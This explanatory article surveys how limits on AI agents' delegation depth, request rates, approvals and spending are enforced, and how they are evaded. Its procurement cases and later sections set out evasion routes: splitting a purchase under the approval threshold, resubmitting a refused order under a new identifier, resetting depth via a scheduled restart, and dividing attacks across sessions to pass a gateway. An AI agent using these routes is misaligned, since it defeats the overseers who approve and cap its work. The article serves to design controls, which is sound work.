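# Deciding When Two AI Agent Requests Are the Same Task for Enforcing Delegation Limits

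## What delegation limits count, and how a new identifier resets the count

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions. With the right tools, it can search a database, send an email or pay an invoice. People usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this makes agents hard to supervise, because an agent picks its operations as it gathers information, and different routes to the same goal can access different data and have different consequences.

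Organisations therefore limit what agents may do with the authority they receive. Many of these limits involve counting, which requires deciding when two requests belong to the same task. Here, a request is one message used to ask for an action or hand work to another agent. A task is the piece of work that a limit is meant to count, and it may take one or more requests.

Agents also hand work to each other. In an example from an article published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to execute the transfer. The payer's original permission is the root grant. A later request's lineage is the recorded chain of handovers that links it back to that grant.

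Coding agents use the same arrangement. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent starts a subagent with a message summarising a piece of work. The subagent, which normally sees none of the earlier conversation, does the work and sends back a summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found five that can create subagents, each by a different mechanism. Honest agents thus routinely break tasks into smaller requests, which is called decomposition. An agent trying to hide the size of a task would do the same, and the individual requests can look alike in both cases.

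### Depth, rate and approval

A depth limit caps the number of handovers in a chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for authorising agents, defines depth-bounded delegation as delegation that may propagate up to a fixed length K. The agent at the top is usually at depth zero, and the agents it creates are at depth one. The default limit is one layer in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, and three in Claude Code. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* page gives five for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. An agent at the limit generally loses the ability to create more agents.

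Depth measures only the length of a delegation chain, not the number of agents. If every agent hands work to five others, a depth limit of three still allows 155 agents below the top one (5 + 25 + 125). Products therefore add separate caps, but these also have gaps. By default, Claude Code does not start a new subagent while 20 are running, but resuming a finished one skips this check, and Anthropic sets no cap on the total number of subagents in a session.

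Rate limits cap how much can happen in a period. The draft internet standard *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) describes a quota as an amount of capacity, measured in units such as requests, that a client may use within a time window. A server can apply several quotas at once, such as 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. Companies limit spending in the same way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that checks a company's calls to AI models and takes specified actions when a user's spending in some scope crosses a threshold within a window. One sample rule sends a warning email at 90% of a monthly allowance and blocks further use at 100%.

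An approval rule requires a person to confirm certain actions before they go ahead. The rule usually tests each action against a condition, often a sum of money. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a simulation of their own company's access-control system with six language models. The simulation blocked refunds above $500, and no forbidden refund went through. But this kind of check applies to one amount at a time, so three refunds of $400 would each pass.

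### The label behind the count

Each of these limits keeps its count against a label, which Polli and colleagues call a partition key. The server gives each key its own quota, and the key may stand for a user, an application, a type of operation, a resource or some combination of them. Agent systems also keep counts by session, access token or task identifier, which is the label a system attaches to a task. In all of these cases, if a limit allows L requests per label and an agent can work under m labels, the agent can make up to m × L requests without breaking the limit, because the count restarts with each new label.

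In Zhou and Zhang's minimal example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both keep to their limits, but together they buy two items. OpenClaw's concurrency limit has a similar structure, since each nested orchestrator (a sub-agent that directs others) gets its own slots for simultaneous runs instead of sharing the top session's. Claude Code instead counts a subagent's requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so creating more subagents doesn't increase the quota.

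Depth counts depend on labels too. A non-AI example is AWS Lambda, Amazon's cloud service for running small programs in response to events. Metadata that travels with each event records how many times the event has already invoked a program. After about 16 runs in the same chain, Lambda stops the next one. AWS defines a chain as the runs that stem from one triggering event, so a new triggering event starts a new chain and restarts the count.

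It is difficult to decide how much one approval should cover. If a Claude Code user answers a background subagent's prompt with a permission that lasts for the session, that permission also applies to the main conversation and the rest of the session. Codex likewise passes the approval choices a user has made during a session to the agents it creates. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead proposes an approval token that can be used only once, for one exact action. A broad label lets one approval cover work the approver never considered, while a narrow label can require asking again about something the approver has already settled.

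Checking authorisation more often does not solve the problem of reset counts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which offers guidance on agents that work across organisations, recommends a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action, especially after handovers, delays and retries. This is sensible because it catches expired or withdrawn permissions, but a request over the limit will still pass if a new identifier has reset the count.

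Sometimes the label is missing. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) examined production payments by AI agents and found that all of them had an agent identifier but only 0.47% had a session identifier. The payments came from six agents, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, a per-session spending limit could have covered almost none of the payments in that system. The O'Reilly article describes a related problem with handovers. When agent A delegates to B and B to C, each handover typically either reuses the original access token or has no token at all. Signed delegation chains are meant to fix this by letting a receiving system verify the earlier handovers.

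### Repeats, parts and shared totals

A better label has to group the right requests together, but "same task" can refer to three different relations between requests. Two requests can be repeats, as when an agent resends an order after getting no reply. They can be parts of one larger task, such as separate orders for a laptop and a monitor for one new employee. Or they can belong to separate tasks that a rule still counts together, such as unrelated purchases that draw on one monthly allowance.

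A repeated request should add nothing to the total, since the company wants one order and one payment. Amounts for parts of the same task should be added together. Amounts for separate tasks should be added together only under a rule meant to span them, such as the monthly allowance.

Which relation between requests matters depends on the limit. If an agent sends the same order twice, a cap on purchases should count one purchase, but a quota that protects a server from overload should count two messages because the server had to handle both. Polli and colleagues let each service decide whether a request uses up quota, and they place authorisation outside the scope of their draft, so this kind of quota may well count the wrong thing for controlling spending. For approval rules, the question is whether a request is part of something the user has already approved. Zhou and Zhang observe that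 several tool calls may carry out a single approved decision, so a new call within the scope of that decision need not trigger a new approval. A depth limit counts only the handovers between a request and its root grant, regardless of repeats or sums.

A system that groups requests makes a false merge when it counts two separate tasks as one, and a false split when it counts one task as several. The same grouping can be correct for one limit and wrong for another.

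### A procurement agent and five cases

A company might run a procurement agent under three limits. The agent needs a manager's approval for any purchase of $500 or more. It may send up to 20 purchase requests a day. It may delegate up to three hops deep, so an agent at the third hop may not delegate further. The five cases below test these limits in different ways.

| Case | What happens | Right outcome | Error to avoid |
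|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | The agent sends a $480 order twice because the first reply was lost | Count once | False split |
| 2. Split | The agent places a $1,350 order as three orders of $450 | Add up | False split |
| 3. Resubmission | A refused $900 order returns reworded, from a new agent under a new identifier | Link to the refusal | False split |
| 4. Restart | An agent at the third hop has a scheduler start a new top-level job, so its depth reads zero | Keep the depth | False split |
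| 5. Coincidence | Two departments each order the same $450 item on the same day | Keep apart | False merge |

In Case 1, the reply is lost, so the agent cannot tell whether the supplier received the order. Either way, the company wants one delivery, one payment of $480 and one request counted against the daily allowance. A false split would risk a double payment and also make the limits too strict. The agent would use two of its 20 daily requests, and a system that adds up related purchases would reach a total of $960 and require an approval that a $480 order does not need.

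In the traffic that Srivastava and Paul generated for their benchmark, about a fifth of payments fail, and 70% of those failures lead to a retry. Of the retries, 65% pay twice because they do not reuse the original idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request is repeated so that the action happens only once. Zhou and Zhang explain that an agent may re-plan after a timeout, and its second attempt may change the details, switch tools or split the request. The second attempt then no longer shares an identifier with the original, a problem that older software mostly lacked.

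In Case 2 no single order reaches $500, but the company spends $1,350 without the manager's approval that the rule requires. This is true even if the agent split the order for an innocent reason, such as three suppliers having one unit each in stock. (Banking law uses the term "structuring" for deliberately dividing a transaction to keep each part under a threshold and avoid a report.) The daily cap limits the number of purchase requests, so the three orders should use up three of the 20. The same messages therefore correctly count as one purchase under the approval rule and as three under the daily cap.

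The $900 order in Case 3 needs approval every time it is submitted, but a second manager who sees what looks like a new order, with no record of the earlier refusal, may approve what the first one turned down. If each fresh review had an independent 10% chance of letting a bad order through, seven submissions would give it a 52% chance overall (1 − 0.9⁷). Linking the new order to the refusal lets whoever decides see the first decision and what has changed since. The new order need not be refused automatically, since the department may have found a better price or a stronger reason.

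Case 4 concerns the chain of authority and can arise without any payment. The new job exists only because an agent three hops down asked for it, so the count should continue from three even though the job looks like a fresh start. If the job is effectively the same agent resuming later, it may run but may not delegate. If it passes the work to a different agent, it is a fourth hop and should not start. Scheduling features make it easy to cause such restarts by accident. OpenClaw gives each "isolated" scheduled run a new session identifier and resets its origin and message routing, so a depth limit that relied on the session alone would miss the earlier hops. Claude Code reduces this risk by removing at least one scheduling tool, ScheduleWakeup, from ordinary subagents.

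Case 5 shows the harm in treating separate orders as one task. If the system adds the two orders together, a manager has to review a $900 purchase that nobody made. If it treats the second order as a retry of the first, one department never receives its item. Both orders still count toward the daily cap of 20 requests, because that cap covers everything the procurement agent buys. The second order may be hard to tell from a retry. Srivastava and Paul note that paying twice for one thing and buying the same thing twice can be identical in amount, service and timing. In their benchmark, the only field that distinguishes the two is a fingerprint unique to each intended purchase.

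## Same origin: tracing requests back to one grant of authority

Under the origin criterion, two requests belong to the same task if their lineages lead back to the same root grant of authority. The criterion is based on authority because an agent may be able to get a new task identifier but still needs authority to act. If a manager authorises a procurement agent to equip a new office, every order that the agent or its sub-agents place under that grant belongs to one task, whatever identifiers the requests have.

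When each request has a single parent, following the parents upward always ends at one root, so every request belongs to exactly one task. The grouping becomes ambiguous when chains merge, as when an agent combines orders that two departments authorised separately and the resulting request has two roots. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record handovers between agents, but it covers only chains without merges and leaves the rest to future extensions.

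### How a token carries its lineage

An agent can prove its authority with an access token, a short piece of signed data that lists what its holder may do. The signature lets a service check who issued the token and whether anyone has altered it. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes how to link these tokens so that a service can check every handover of authority.

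The chain starts with a root token, which the issuer signs with a key that services already trust. It lists the permitted actions and targets, any limits on amounts, an expiry time and a maximum depth. The root token has depth zero, and when the agent holding it delegates work, the sub-agent receives a child token at depth one. If the sub-agent delegates further, the next token has depth two. Each child token also contains a hash computed from every byte of its parent, so the hash no longer matches if anyone alters the parent or swaps in a more permissive one.

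A child token may narrow its parent's authority but not widen it. It can't add actions, raise a limit or last longer, and it can't leave out a restriction, because a missing restriction would mean no limit. Asor calculates the child's authority as the overlap between what the parent has and what the child requests. Suppose a procurement agent may order any goods for up to $499 until 6 p.m., and a sub-agent requests authority to buy furniture for up to $800 until midnight. The sub-agent may buy furniture for up to $499 until 6 p.m. This rule stops an agent that has fallen for malicious instructions from creating a helper more powerful than itself. It also makes the root grant a meaningful origin, since all of a child's authority comes from it.

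When an agent asks a service to do something, it presents the whole chain. The service then makes eight checks and refuses the request at the first failure:

1. Every token has a valid signature, and the root's signature comes from a trusted key.
2. The hash in each child matches its parent.
3. The depths run 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the last depth is below the root's maximum.
4. No child has more authority than its parent.
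5. No token in the chain has expired, and no child outlasts its parent.
6. The sender holds the private key that matches the last token.
7. No token is on the list of revoked tokens.
8. The last token permits the requested action.

Because the last depth must be below the maximum, a company that allows three handovers has to set the maximum to four. The third check also uses only the root's maximum, so it doesn't enforce a lower maximum that an agent partway down the chain sets for its own descendants.

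A service can do all this without contacting a central server, except to fetch the revocation list occasionally. But the checks don't keep a count, so in Case 2 a token that permits orders under $500 would pass them for each of the three $450 orders. The format also doesn't limit the number of children per parent. Lineage shows which requests to add up, but tracking the total requires a running balance shared by the whole chain, which the next section covers.

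Systems differ in who signs each handover, and Asor does not specify whose key must sign a child token. This is a significant gap, because trust in the chain depends on the rule about who may extend it. Liu and colleagues have a central authorisation server sign every handover and recommend that the delegating agent sign too. Requiring both signatures prevents a compromised server from inventing a handover and an agent from later denying one.

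### Recording a chain and limiting it

A system can record a delegation chain without limiting it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to exchange one access token for another within OAuth, a widely used system for letting one application act on a user's behalf. The new token can contain an "act" claim that names the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside it. But Asor points out that a service considers only the current actor when deciding what to allow, and keeps the earlier names for audits. According to Liu and colleagues, the authorisation server compiles this list alone, without proof from the agents that delegated. The standard does not specify whether an actor that exchanges its token twice should appear twice, so the length of the list does not reliably show how many times authority was delegated.

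Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 try to close these gaps. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, and they expire after at most six months. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which expires on 17 December 2026, defines six ways to preserve and validate the list of actors. Liu and colleagues go further by recording the permissions granted at each handover and requiring them to be at least as narrow as those granted at the last. They make a cap on depth optional.

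*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) limits delegation depth through a central token service. At each handover, the receiving agent asks the service for a replacement token before it calls anything else. The service adds one to a hop count and refuses to issue the token once the count passes the company's maximum. The transaction identifier stays the same throughout, so it could act as a task identifier that agents cannot change. The hop count will be too low if an agent passes on its token without replacing it, so Raut requires replacement wherever a company relies on the count.

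Raut's draft is one person's extension of *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), which is an official work item of the task force's OAuth group. None of the drafts in the table below has that status.

| Design | Record of the chain | Limit on the chain | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Nested list of actors | None from the nested list | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
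| Liu and colleagues | Signed record of each handover | Narrowing; depth optional | Draft, expires 8 December 2026 |
| Raut | Hop count and list of services | Narrowing; depth, if agents replace tokens | Draft, expired 23 November 2026 |
| Asor | Linked tokens | Narrowing and depth | Draft, expires 28 February 2027 |
| AIP | Signed blocks in one token | Narrowing and depth | Research system |
| AgentCap | Signed chain of tokens | Depth, lifetime and number of calls | Research system |

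The last two rows are working implementations. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) puts the whole chain into one token. The person or system that starts the work signs a first block with the permissions, a budget ceiling and a maximum depth. Each agent that delegates then adds a narrower block and signs it with its own key. Prakash tried 600 attacks in six categories, including attempts to exceed the maximum depth, and AIP rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the system detects invalid chains, but an agent with a valid new root could start a new chain that passes the same checks.

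In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) count delegation depth downward, so a child token's remaining depth must be strictly smaller than its parent's. The child must also keep the parent's action and resource, and its lifetime and call budget cannot exceed the parent's. A gateway between the agent and its tools follows the chain from the child to the root and checks that every handover has a valid signature, follows these limits and has not been revoked. In two test scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

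*Overlaying Governance* stores delegation chains in a graph instead of in tokens, and a central engine consults the graph at each request. An agent may open a folder only if a path of delegations leads to the agent from a user who may open that folder, and only while the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. Removing one link ends access for every agent whose only path ran through it. The framework also requires every path to start with a person, which matters for restarts.

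### Limits that hold within one session

*Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, combines lineage with a more extensive set of limits. Every tool call passes through a gateway that the language model cannot bypass. At the start of a session, the gateway creates a signed record of the agents' authority with six ceilings:

- delegation depth
- cumulative "blast radius", a score for potential damage
- irreversible effects
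- the sensitivity of the data involved
- combinations of actions across different domains
- computing cost.

Agents cannot negotiate these ceilings, which can only stay the same or fall as work passes down the chain.

The paper includes a proof that the damage within an agent's reach cannot grow down the chain. It gives each resource a damage score and defines the reach of agent i as

reach(i) = the resources r in scope(i) with score(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i).

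scope(i) is the set of resources agent i may use, and used(i) is how much of the damage budget the chain has consumed. A child's scope lies within its parent's, and its ceiling is no higher. The child also inherits its parent's used budget, so it never has more budget left than its parent. Any resource within the child's reach is therefore also within the parent's. The same reasoning applies at each handover, so the result holds for the whole chain.

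By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each handover. In the paper's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.1. It has 0.9 left, enough to reach any of the three. The second agent has 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 left and can no longer reach the database. The third has 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39 left and can reach only the calendar entry. The proof covers one delegation path at a time, so it doesn't by itself bound what many parallel sub-agents could do together.

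Some harms require several actions, each permitted on its own. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email could leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The gateway therefore records the types of action agents have taken in the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited pair. This works even if one sub-agent reads the document and another tries to send it. The gateway can also prohibit longer sequences, to catch leaks that avoid every prohibited pair.

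A second proof covers these combinations. If every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list, no series of permitted actions can produce such an outcome, because the gateway refuses the second action in a pair when the first is already in the history. The proof also requires the gateway to handle requests one at a time and the list to stay fixed during the session.

Writing a complete list is the difficult part. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through malicious text in the data agents read, the complete list stopped all 544 data theft attempts, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

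The author tested the implementation on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers. The gateway gave the expected result every time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. These scenarios check that the software follows its own rules, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks its designer did not anticipate.

A further test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The author inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model, so the result depends mainly on the gateway rather than on how well a particular model resists manipulation. Data theft succeeded in 75–100% of attempts without the gateway, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. The success rate for manipulating records, such as changing a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across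 all attack types, 18 attacks still succeeded with the gateway, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the user's own task.

The gateway also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a user task and an attack, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions. The largest drop was in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting.

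All these guarantees assume that the adversary cannot act across sessions. Each session has its own action history, which starts empty. In a separate set of 24 attack variants, the gateway blocked 23 and admitted the one that divided its actions between sessions. The paper acknowledges this limitation and identifies lineage records that outlast a session as the way to address it.

This assumption excludes the scheduled restart in Case 4. The proof that reach cannot grow applies separately to the old session and the new one, so it does not rule out the old session causing the new one.

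### When agents can obtain a fresh grant

Other lineage systems have the same weakness. An agent that cannot forge signatures cannot remove itself from its chain, and if it also cannot widen its authority, everything it does under that chain derives from the root grant. It can then escape the count only by acting under a different root grant, which restarts the count just as a new task identifier does. Lineage can therefore settle whether requests belong to the same task only if agents cannot obtain a new root grant, either directly or by getting someone or something else to issue one. New accounts, covered in a later section, are another source of new grants.

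**Schedulers** are the source in Case 4. Raut explicitly allows an agent to start work in response to an event or a schedule. The agent is then the subject of the transaction, and a new hop count starts at one. AIP likewise lets a system sign the first block. *Overlaying Governance* is stricter and allows agents to act only under a user's delegation. But requiring a person at the root is not enough if an agent can use that person's standing permission to start new chains.

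A better rule would give each job the lineage of whoever scheduled it. A nightly stock check that a manager scheduled would start at depth zero under the manager's grant, while the job in Case 4 would stay at depth three.

Asor's format makes this rule difficult to apply. Every token in the chain must be unexpired when the service checks it, and Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain. This keeps old authority from remaining usable, but it also means that a job that runs tomorrow usually can't present today's chain. The job needs a new root token, which must have a depth of zero, so the earlier delegation count is lost.

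A scheduler could solve this by storing the lineage separately from the permission, so the job gets a new token but keeps its old depth. The draft by Liu and colleagues already includes a reference to the original consent, which later handovers in a chain should repeat. A company could copy that reference into the new job's token, although the draft does not describe this use.

Stored memory can break the chain without any delegation. One agent might save an unfinished plan in a shared file, and another might later continue it under its own grant. Suresh and Gao keep information separate from authority, so reading the file doesn't give the second agent the first one's permissions, but its own may be sufficient. They leave persistent memory and work across sessions to future research.

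One remedy is to attach the root grant's identifier to everything an agent saves. Any session that acts on a saved plan would then count toward the original task. But if agents share a large memory, a session may read notes from dozens of tasks, and linking it to all of them would cause false merges. The system would need to identify which notes led to the request.

Human relaunches are harder to classify. If an agent stops at a limit and its user restarts it, the user may be entitled to issue a new root grant. The criterion then treats the new run as a separate task. That is reasonable if the user knew about the limit and decided to allow more work, but less so if the user saw only a message that the agent had stopped. The approval screen in the proposal by Liu and colleagues shows the receiving agent, its permissions and a summary of the operation. For a relaunch, it should also show the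 earlier run, how much of the limit that run used and any refusals.

In Case 3, a refused $900 order returns reworded, from a new agent under a new identifier. If both agents work under the same root grant, lineage still connects the two orders, but it also connects them to every other order under that grant. This reduces the number of earlier orders to compare, but to recognise the new order as a resubmission, the system must save the refusal and compare the goods, supplier and price. If the second agent has a fresh root grant, lineage provides no link.

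### One grant for many tasks

A broad root grant causes the opposite error. In Case 5, two departments each order the same $450 item on the same day. If each department head issued a separate grant, lineage correctly treats the orders as separate tasks. If the procurement agent works under one standing grant from the finance director, both orders have the same root, and the criterion treats them as one task. The result depends on how the company issued its permissions, even though the purchases are identical in both versions.

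Standing grants are likely to be common because they spare people repeated approvals. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent delegate inventory operations to any agent in a given domain. Months of unrelated stock checks could then share one root. If an approval rule added up everything under such a grant, a company would soon need a manager's approval for even minor purchases.

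The company could issue a new grant for each task, but people would have to approve more grants and might stop reading them carefully. Or it could keep the standing grant and compare requests at a lower point in the chain. Each department's order would start its own branch, and the approval rule would add up purchases within a branch. The two orders in Case 5 would be on separate branches, while the three $450 orders in Case 2 would share one.

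The agent must not control where a branch begins, or it could start a new one for each part of a split purchase. AIP requires every delegation to include a description of its purpose, but the delegating agent writes that description. A safer starting point is a record that the agent cannot create, such as a purchase request from an employee. The company does not have to apply its other limits per branch. It can still count the 20 daily requests across the whole standing grant and measure depth from the root.

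## Same budget: limits that splitting cannot enlarge

A company can sometimes avoid deciding which requests belong together by giving each root grant a single balance and charging every request under the grant to that balance. If the procurement agent starts with $2,000, three orders of $450 leave $650, and so does one order of $1,350. Creating new task identifiers or sub-agents doesn't let the agent spend more, because neither adds money to the balance.

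The company still needs lineage to know which balance to charge, but it doesn't have to compare the wording of requests or guess what the agent was trying to do.

### Dividing a budget without copying it

Delegation makes this harder because each sub-agent needs to know how much it may spend. One method is to write a spending ceiling into each child's token, no higher than the parent's. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that AIP's dollar ceiling applies to each token in this way, so other software has to track the total. But an agent with $2,000 left can give three sub-agents a ceiling of $2,000 each. Every handover obeys the rule, yet the sub-agents can spend $6,000 between them.

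Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give a conservation rule that closes this gap. Whenever an agent delegates,

kept + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where B is the agent's remaining budget, b₁ to bₙ are the children's allocations, and "kept" is the amount the agent retains for itself. An agent with $2,000 could keep $500 and give three sub-agents $500 each. A sub-agent could then divide its $500 further but not increase it, so the total stays at $2,000 however many levels of delegation follow.

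The rule also requires the parent to reserve each share atomically, meaning in one step that no other request can interrupt. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested what happens without this. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a language model call that used 23. In all 30 trials, all three agents checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so all three calls went ahead and used 69 units. When each agent had to check the balance and reserve its units in a single step, no trial went over budget. The set-up was nearly deterministic, so the trials show how the fault arises but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

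Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of overruns from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026, including one of a user losing about $2,150. Because Khan chose projects partly for having such problems on record, these reports show that overruns recur but not how common they are. The full catalogue also includes 47 related entries, such as requests for missing budget features. Across all entries, retry loops were the most frequent cause.

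Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, apply a conservation rule to budgets for language-model use. Their system holds back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and divides the rest among the agents equally, by expected difficulty or by negotiation. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a shared pool. They tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents on each, and counted violations in the allocations, which never exceeded the total. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) from an allocation of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The number of tokens a model call will use is unknown until the call finishes, so a monitor that checks between calls can't stop a call from exceeding the budget, though it can stop the next one.

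*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that make cryptocurrency payments. A sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the system also debits each of the sub-agent's payments from the parent. An agent and all its descendants together therefore cannot spend more than that agent's own limits. Wang provides working software and an evaluation plan, but no results yet.

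### When a timed-out payment goes through

Even correct allocations can lead to overspending if a payment's outcome is unclear. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and allocates one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A then sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed and refunds its unit, which B spends on another payment. A's original payment then completes, bringing the total to three.

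A longer timeout would not solve this. When the coordinator decides on the refund, a payment that never happened looks exactly like one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is reliable evidence of its outcome. Their first equation accounts for every unit of the budget:

Available + In transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

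Available units are free to spend, and units in transit are moving from one agent to another. Reserved units are set aside for an action that the system has not yet sent. Once the action may have gone out, its units are in quarantine. Committed units have paid for a confirmed action, and forfeited units are ones that an administrator has written off because the outcome never became clear. In the example, the safe sequence looks like this:

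| Step | Available | Quarantined | Committed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator allocates one unit each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B's payment succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A's payment goes out, no reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A's payment turns out to have succeeded | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Nothing is available after the third step, so B cannot make an extra payment.

This equation is not enough by itself. In the unsafe sequence, the refund moves A's unit back to "available" and B's second payment moves it to "committed". The ledger still adds up to two, although three payments have happened. A second condition therefore ties the ledger to events outside it:

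for every effect ι, exactly one operation o covers ι, and Exposure ≤ B.

Every real payment must correspond to exactly one entry still charged to the budget, and no entry can cover two payments. Exposure is the actual cost of confirmed payments plus the maximum cost of uncertain ones, and it must stay within the budget B.

To satisfy both conditions, the system reserves the maximum cost and saves a record before it sends anything. It then moves the money into quarantine and signs a permit, which a gateway checks before it accepts the payment. When a genuine receipt arrives, the system commits the actual cost and releases the rest. It releases the full amount only with proof that the payment has not happened and can no longer happen, so the gateway must block the old request in case it arrives late. If neither a receipt nor this proof appears, the money stays in quarantine or an administrator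 writes it off.

In Case 1, the system would keep the $480 order charged against the budget while it checks with the supplier. But if the agent orders again under a new idempotency key, the system may treat this as another purchase and reserve another $480. The budget limits the total cost of such duplicates but does not prevent them.

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol maintains both conditions through crashes, lost messages and duplicates, provided that:

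- nobody can forge a grant, and the issuer creates each one only once
- each database saves a change completely or not at all, and keeps it after a crash
- the system correctly identifies every action and its cost category, even when a request passes between different protocols
- the gateway recognises repeats and rejects new requests from agents whose share has moved elsewhere
- the gateway can enforce a maximum charge for each action
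- receipts and proofs of non-payment are genuine, complete and consistent
- agents have no way to act except through the gateway.

A system provably cannot enforce a shared budget while letting disconnected agents spend freely from its unallocated part. Suppose one unallocated unit remains when a network failure cuts two agents off from each other. If each agent may spend the unit without consulting the other, both might do so and exceed the budget. The system has to assign the unit to one of them in advance or make them wait.

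To test the design, Zhu and Wang used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. It found no violation in the 16,592 states of the payment model, which had two units of budget and two actors. They also built a small prototype and ran it through ten scenarios, with nine crashes forced at awkward moments, and again found no violation. When they changed the rules to give refunds after a timeout, the checks detected the resulting overspending. The tests used no language model or real payment provider, and the prototype omitted budget transfers between separate databases. The results support the protocol's logic but are weak evidence about how a full payment system would perform.

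The design also helps when delegation chains merge, which makes their lineage ambiguous. An agent that combines results from two branches can receive budget from both only if the two shares come from the same root grant and do not overlap, so that no unit is counted twice.

### Limits that refill over time

A balance is simplest when it is never refilled. Rate limits refill the allowance over time, and how they refill it can create another way to exceed the intended limit.

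With a fixed window, the count toward the procurement agent's limit of 20 requests a day resets at midnight. The agent could send 20 requests at 11:58 p.m. and another 20 at 12:01 a.m., for a total of 40 within three minutes, without breaking the limit. In effect, the date is part of the label that identifies each count.

A sliding window counts the requests in the previous 24 hours instead. After 20 requests at 11:58 p.m., the next could pass only at 11:58 p.m. the following day. The system must store the time of every recent request. A version that needs less storage keeps one total per calendar day and assumes that yesterday's requests were evenly spread. At 6 a.m., three-quarters of the previous 24 hours fell on the day before, so the system counts 20 × 0.75 = 15 of yesterday's requests and allows 5 more. If all 20 came just before midnight, 25 requests would pass in about six hours.

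A token bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a day. Each token permits one request and is unrelated to access tokens or the text tokens that language models process. A request that arrives when the bucket is empty must wait or fail. Over t days, the agent can send at most b + rt requests. A bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 20 a day gains one token every 72 minutes. This prevents the burst at midnight but still allows up to 40 requests in 24 hours if the bucket starts full. To guarantee no more than 20 requests in any 24 hours, b + r must not exceed 20. For example, the company could choose a capacity of 5 and a refill of 15 a day.

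| Method | Most requests within minutes | Most requests in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily window of 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Exact sliding window of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bucket of 20, refilling at 20 a day | 20 | 40 |
| Bucket of 5, refilling at 15 a day | 5 | 20 |

The small bucket limits bursts most strictly, which may suit a company that wants time to notice a problem. But it would delay an honest agent with ten orders to place at once. A sliding window avoids that delay because it permits the full 20 immediately. Wang acknowledges this weakness in AESP, whose rolling daily and weekly limits could still let an agent spend its remaining daily budget within seconds.

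All of these methods need a single counter for everything under the grant, not one for each sub-agent.

### What the argument takes for granted

Splitting a task into several requests cannot enlarge a budget if the limited quantity adds up across requests, every action passes through the gate that deducts from the balance, and one issuer holds that balance, but each of these conditions can fail.

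Amounts of money can be added together if they are in the same currency. AESP keeps a separate limit for each type of asset and does not convert between them, so an agent with a daily limit worth $500 in each of three assets could spend $1,500 a day. Zhu and Wang allow conversion only under a signed rule that sets the rate and the rounding. A company that wanted one cap across all three assets would need such a rule.

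Requests also add up, but limiting their number encourages agents to combine them. An agent can use less of its daily request allowance by putting ten purchases into one request. A limit on requests therefore needs a spending limit as well. Delegation depth doesn't add up across branches. The harm from disclosing information doesn't add up either, because two documents that are harmless separately may be damaging together.

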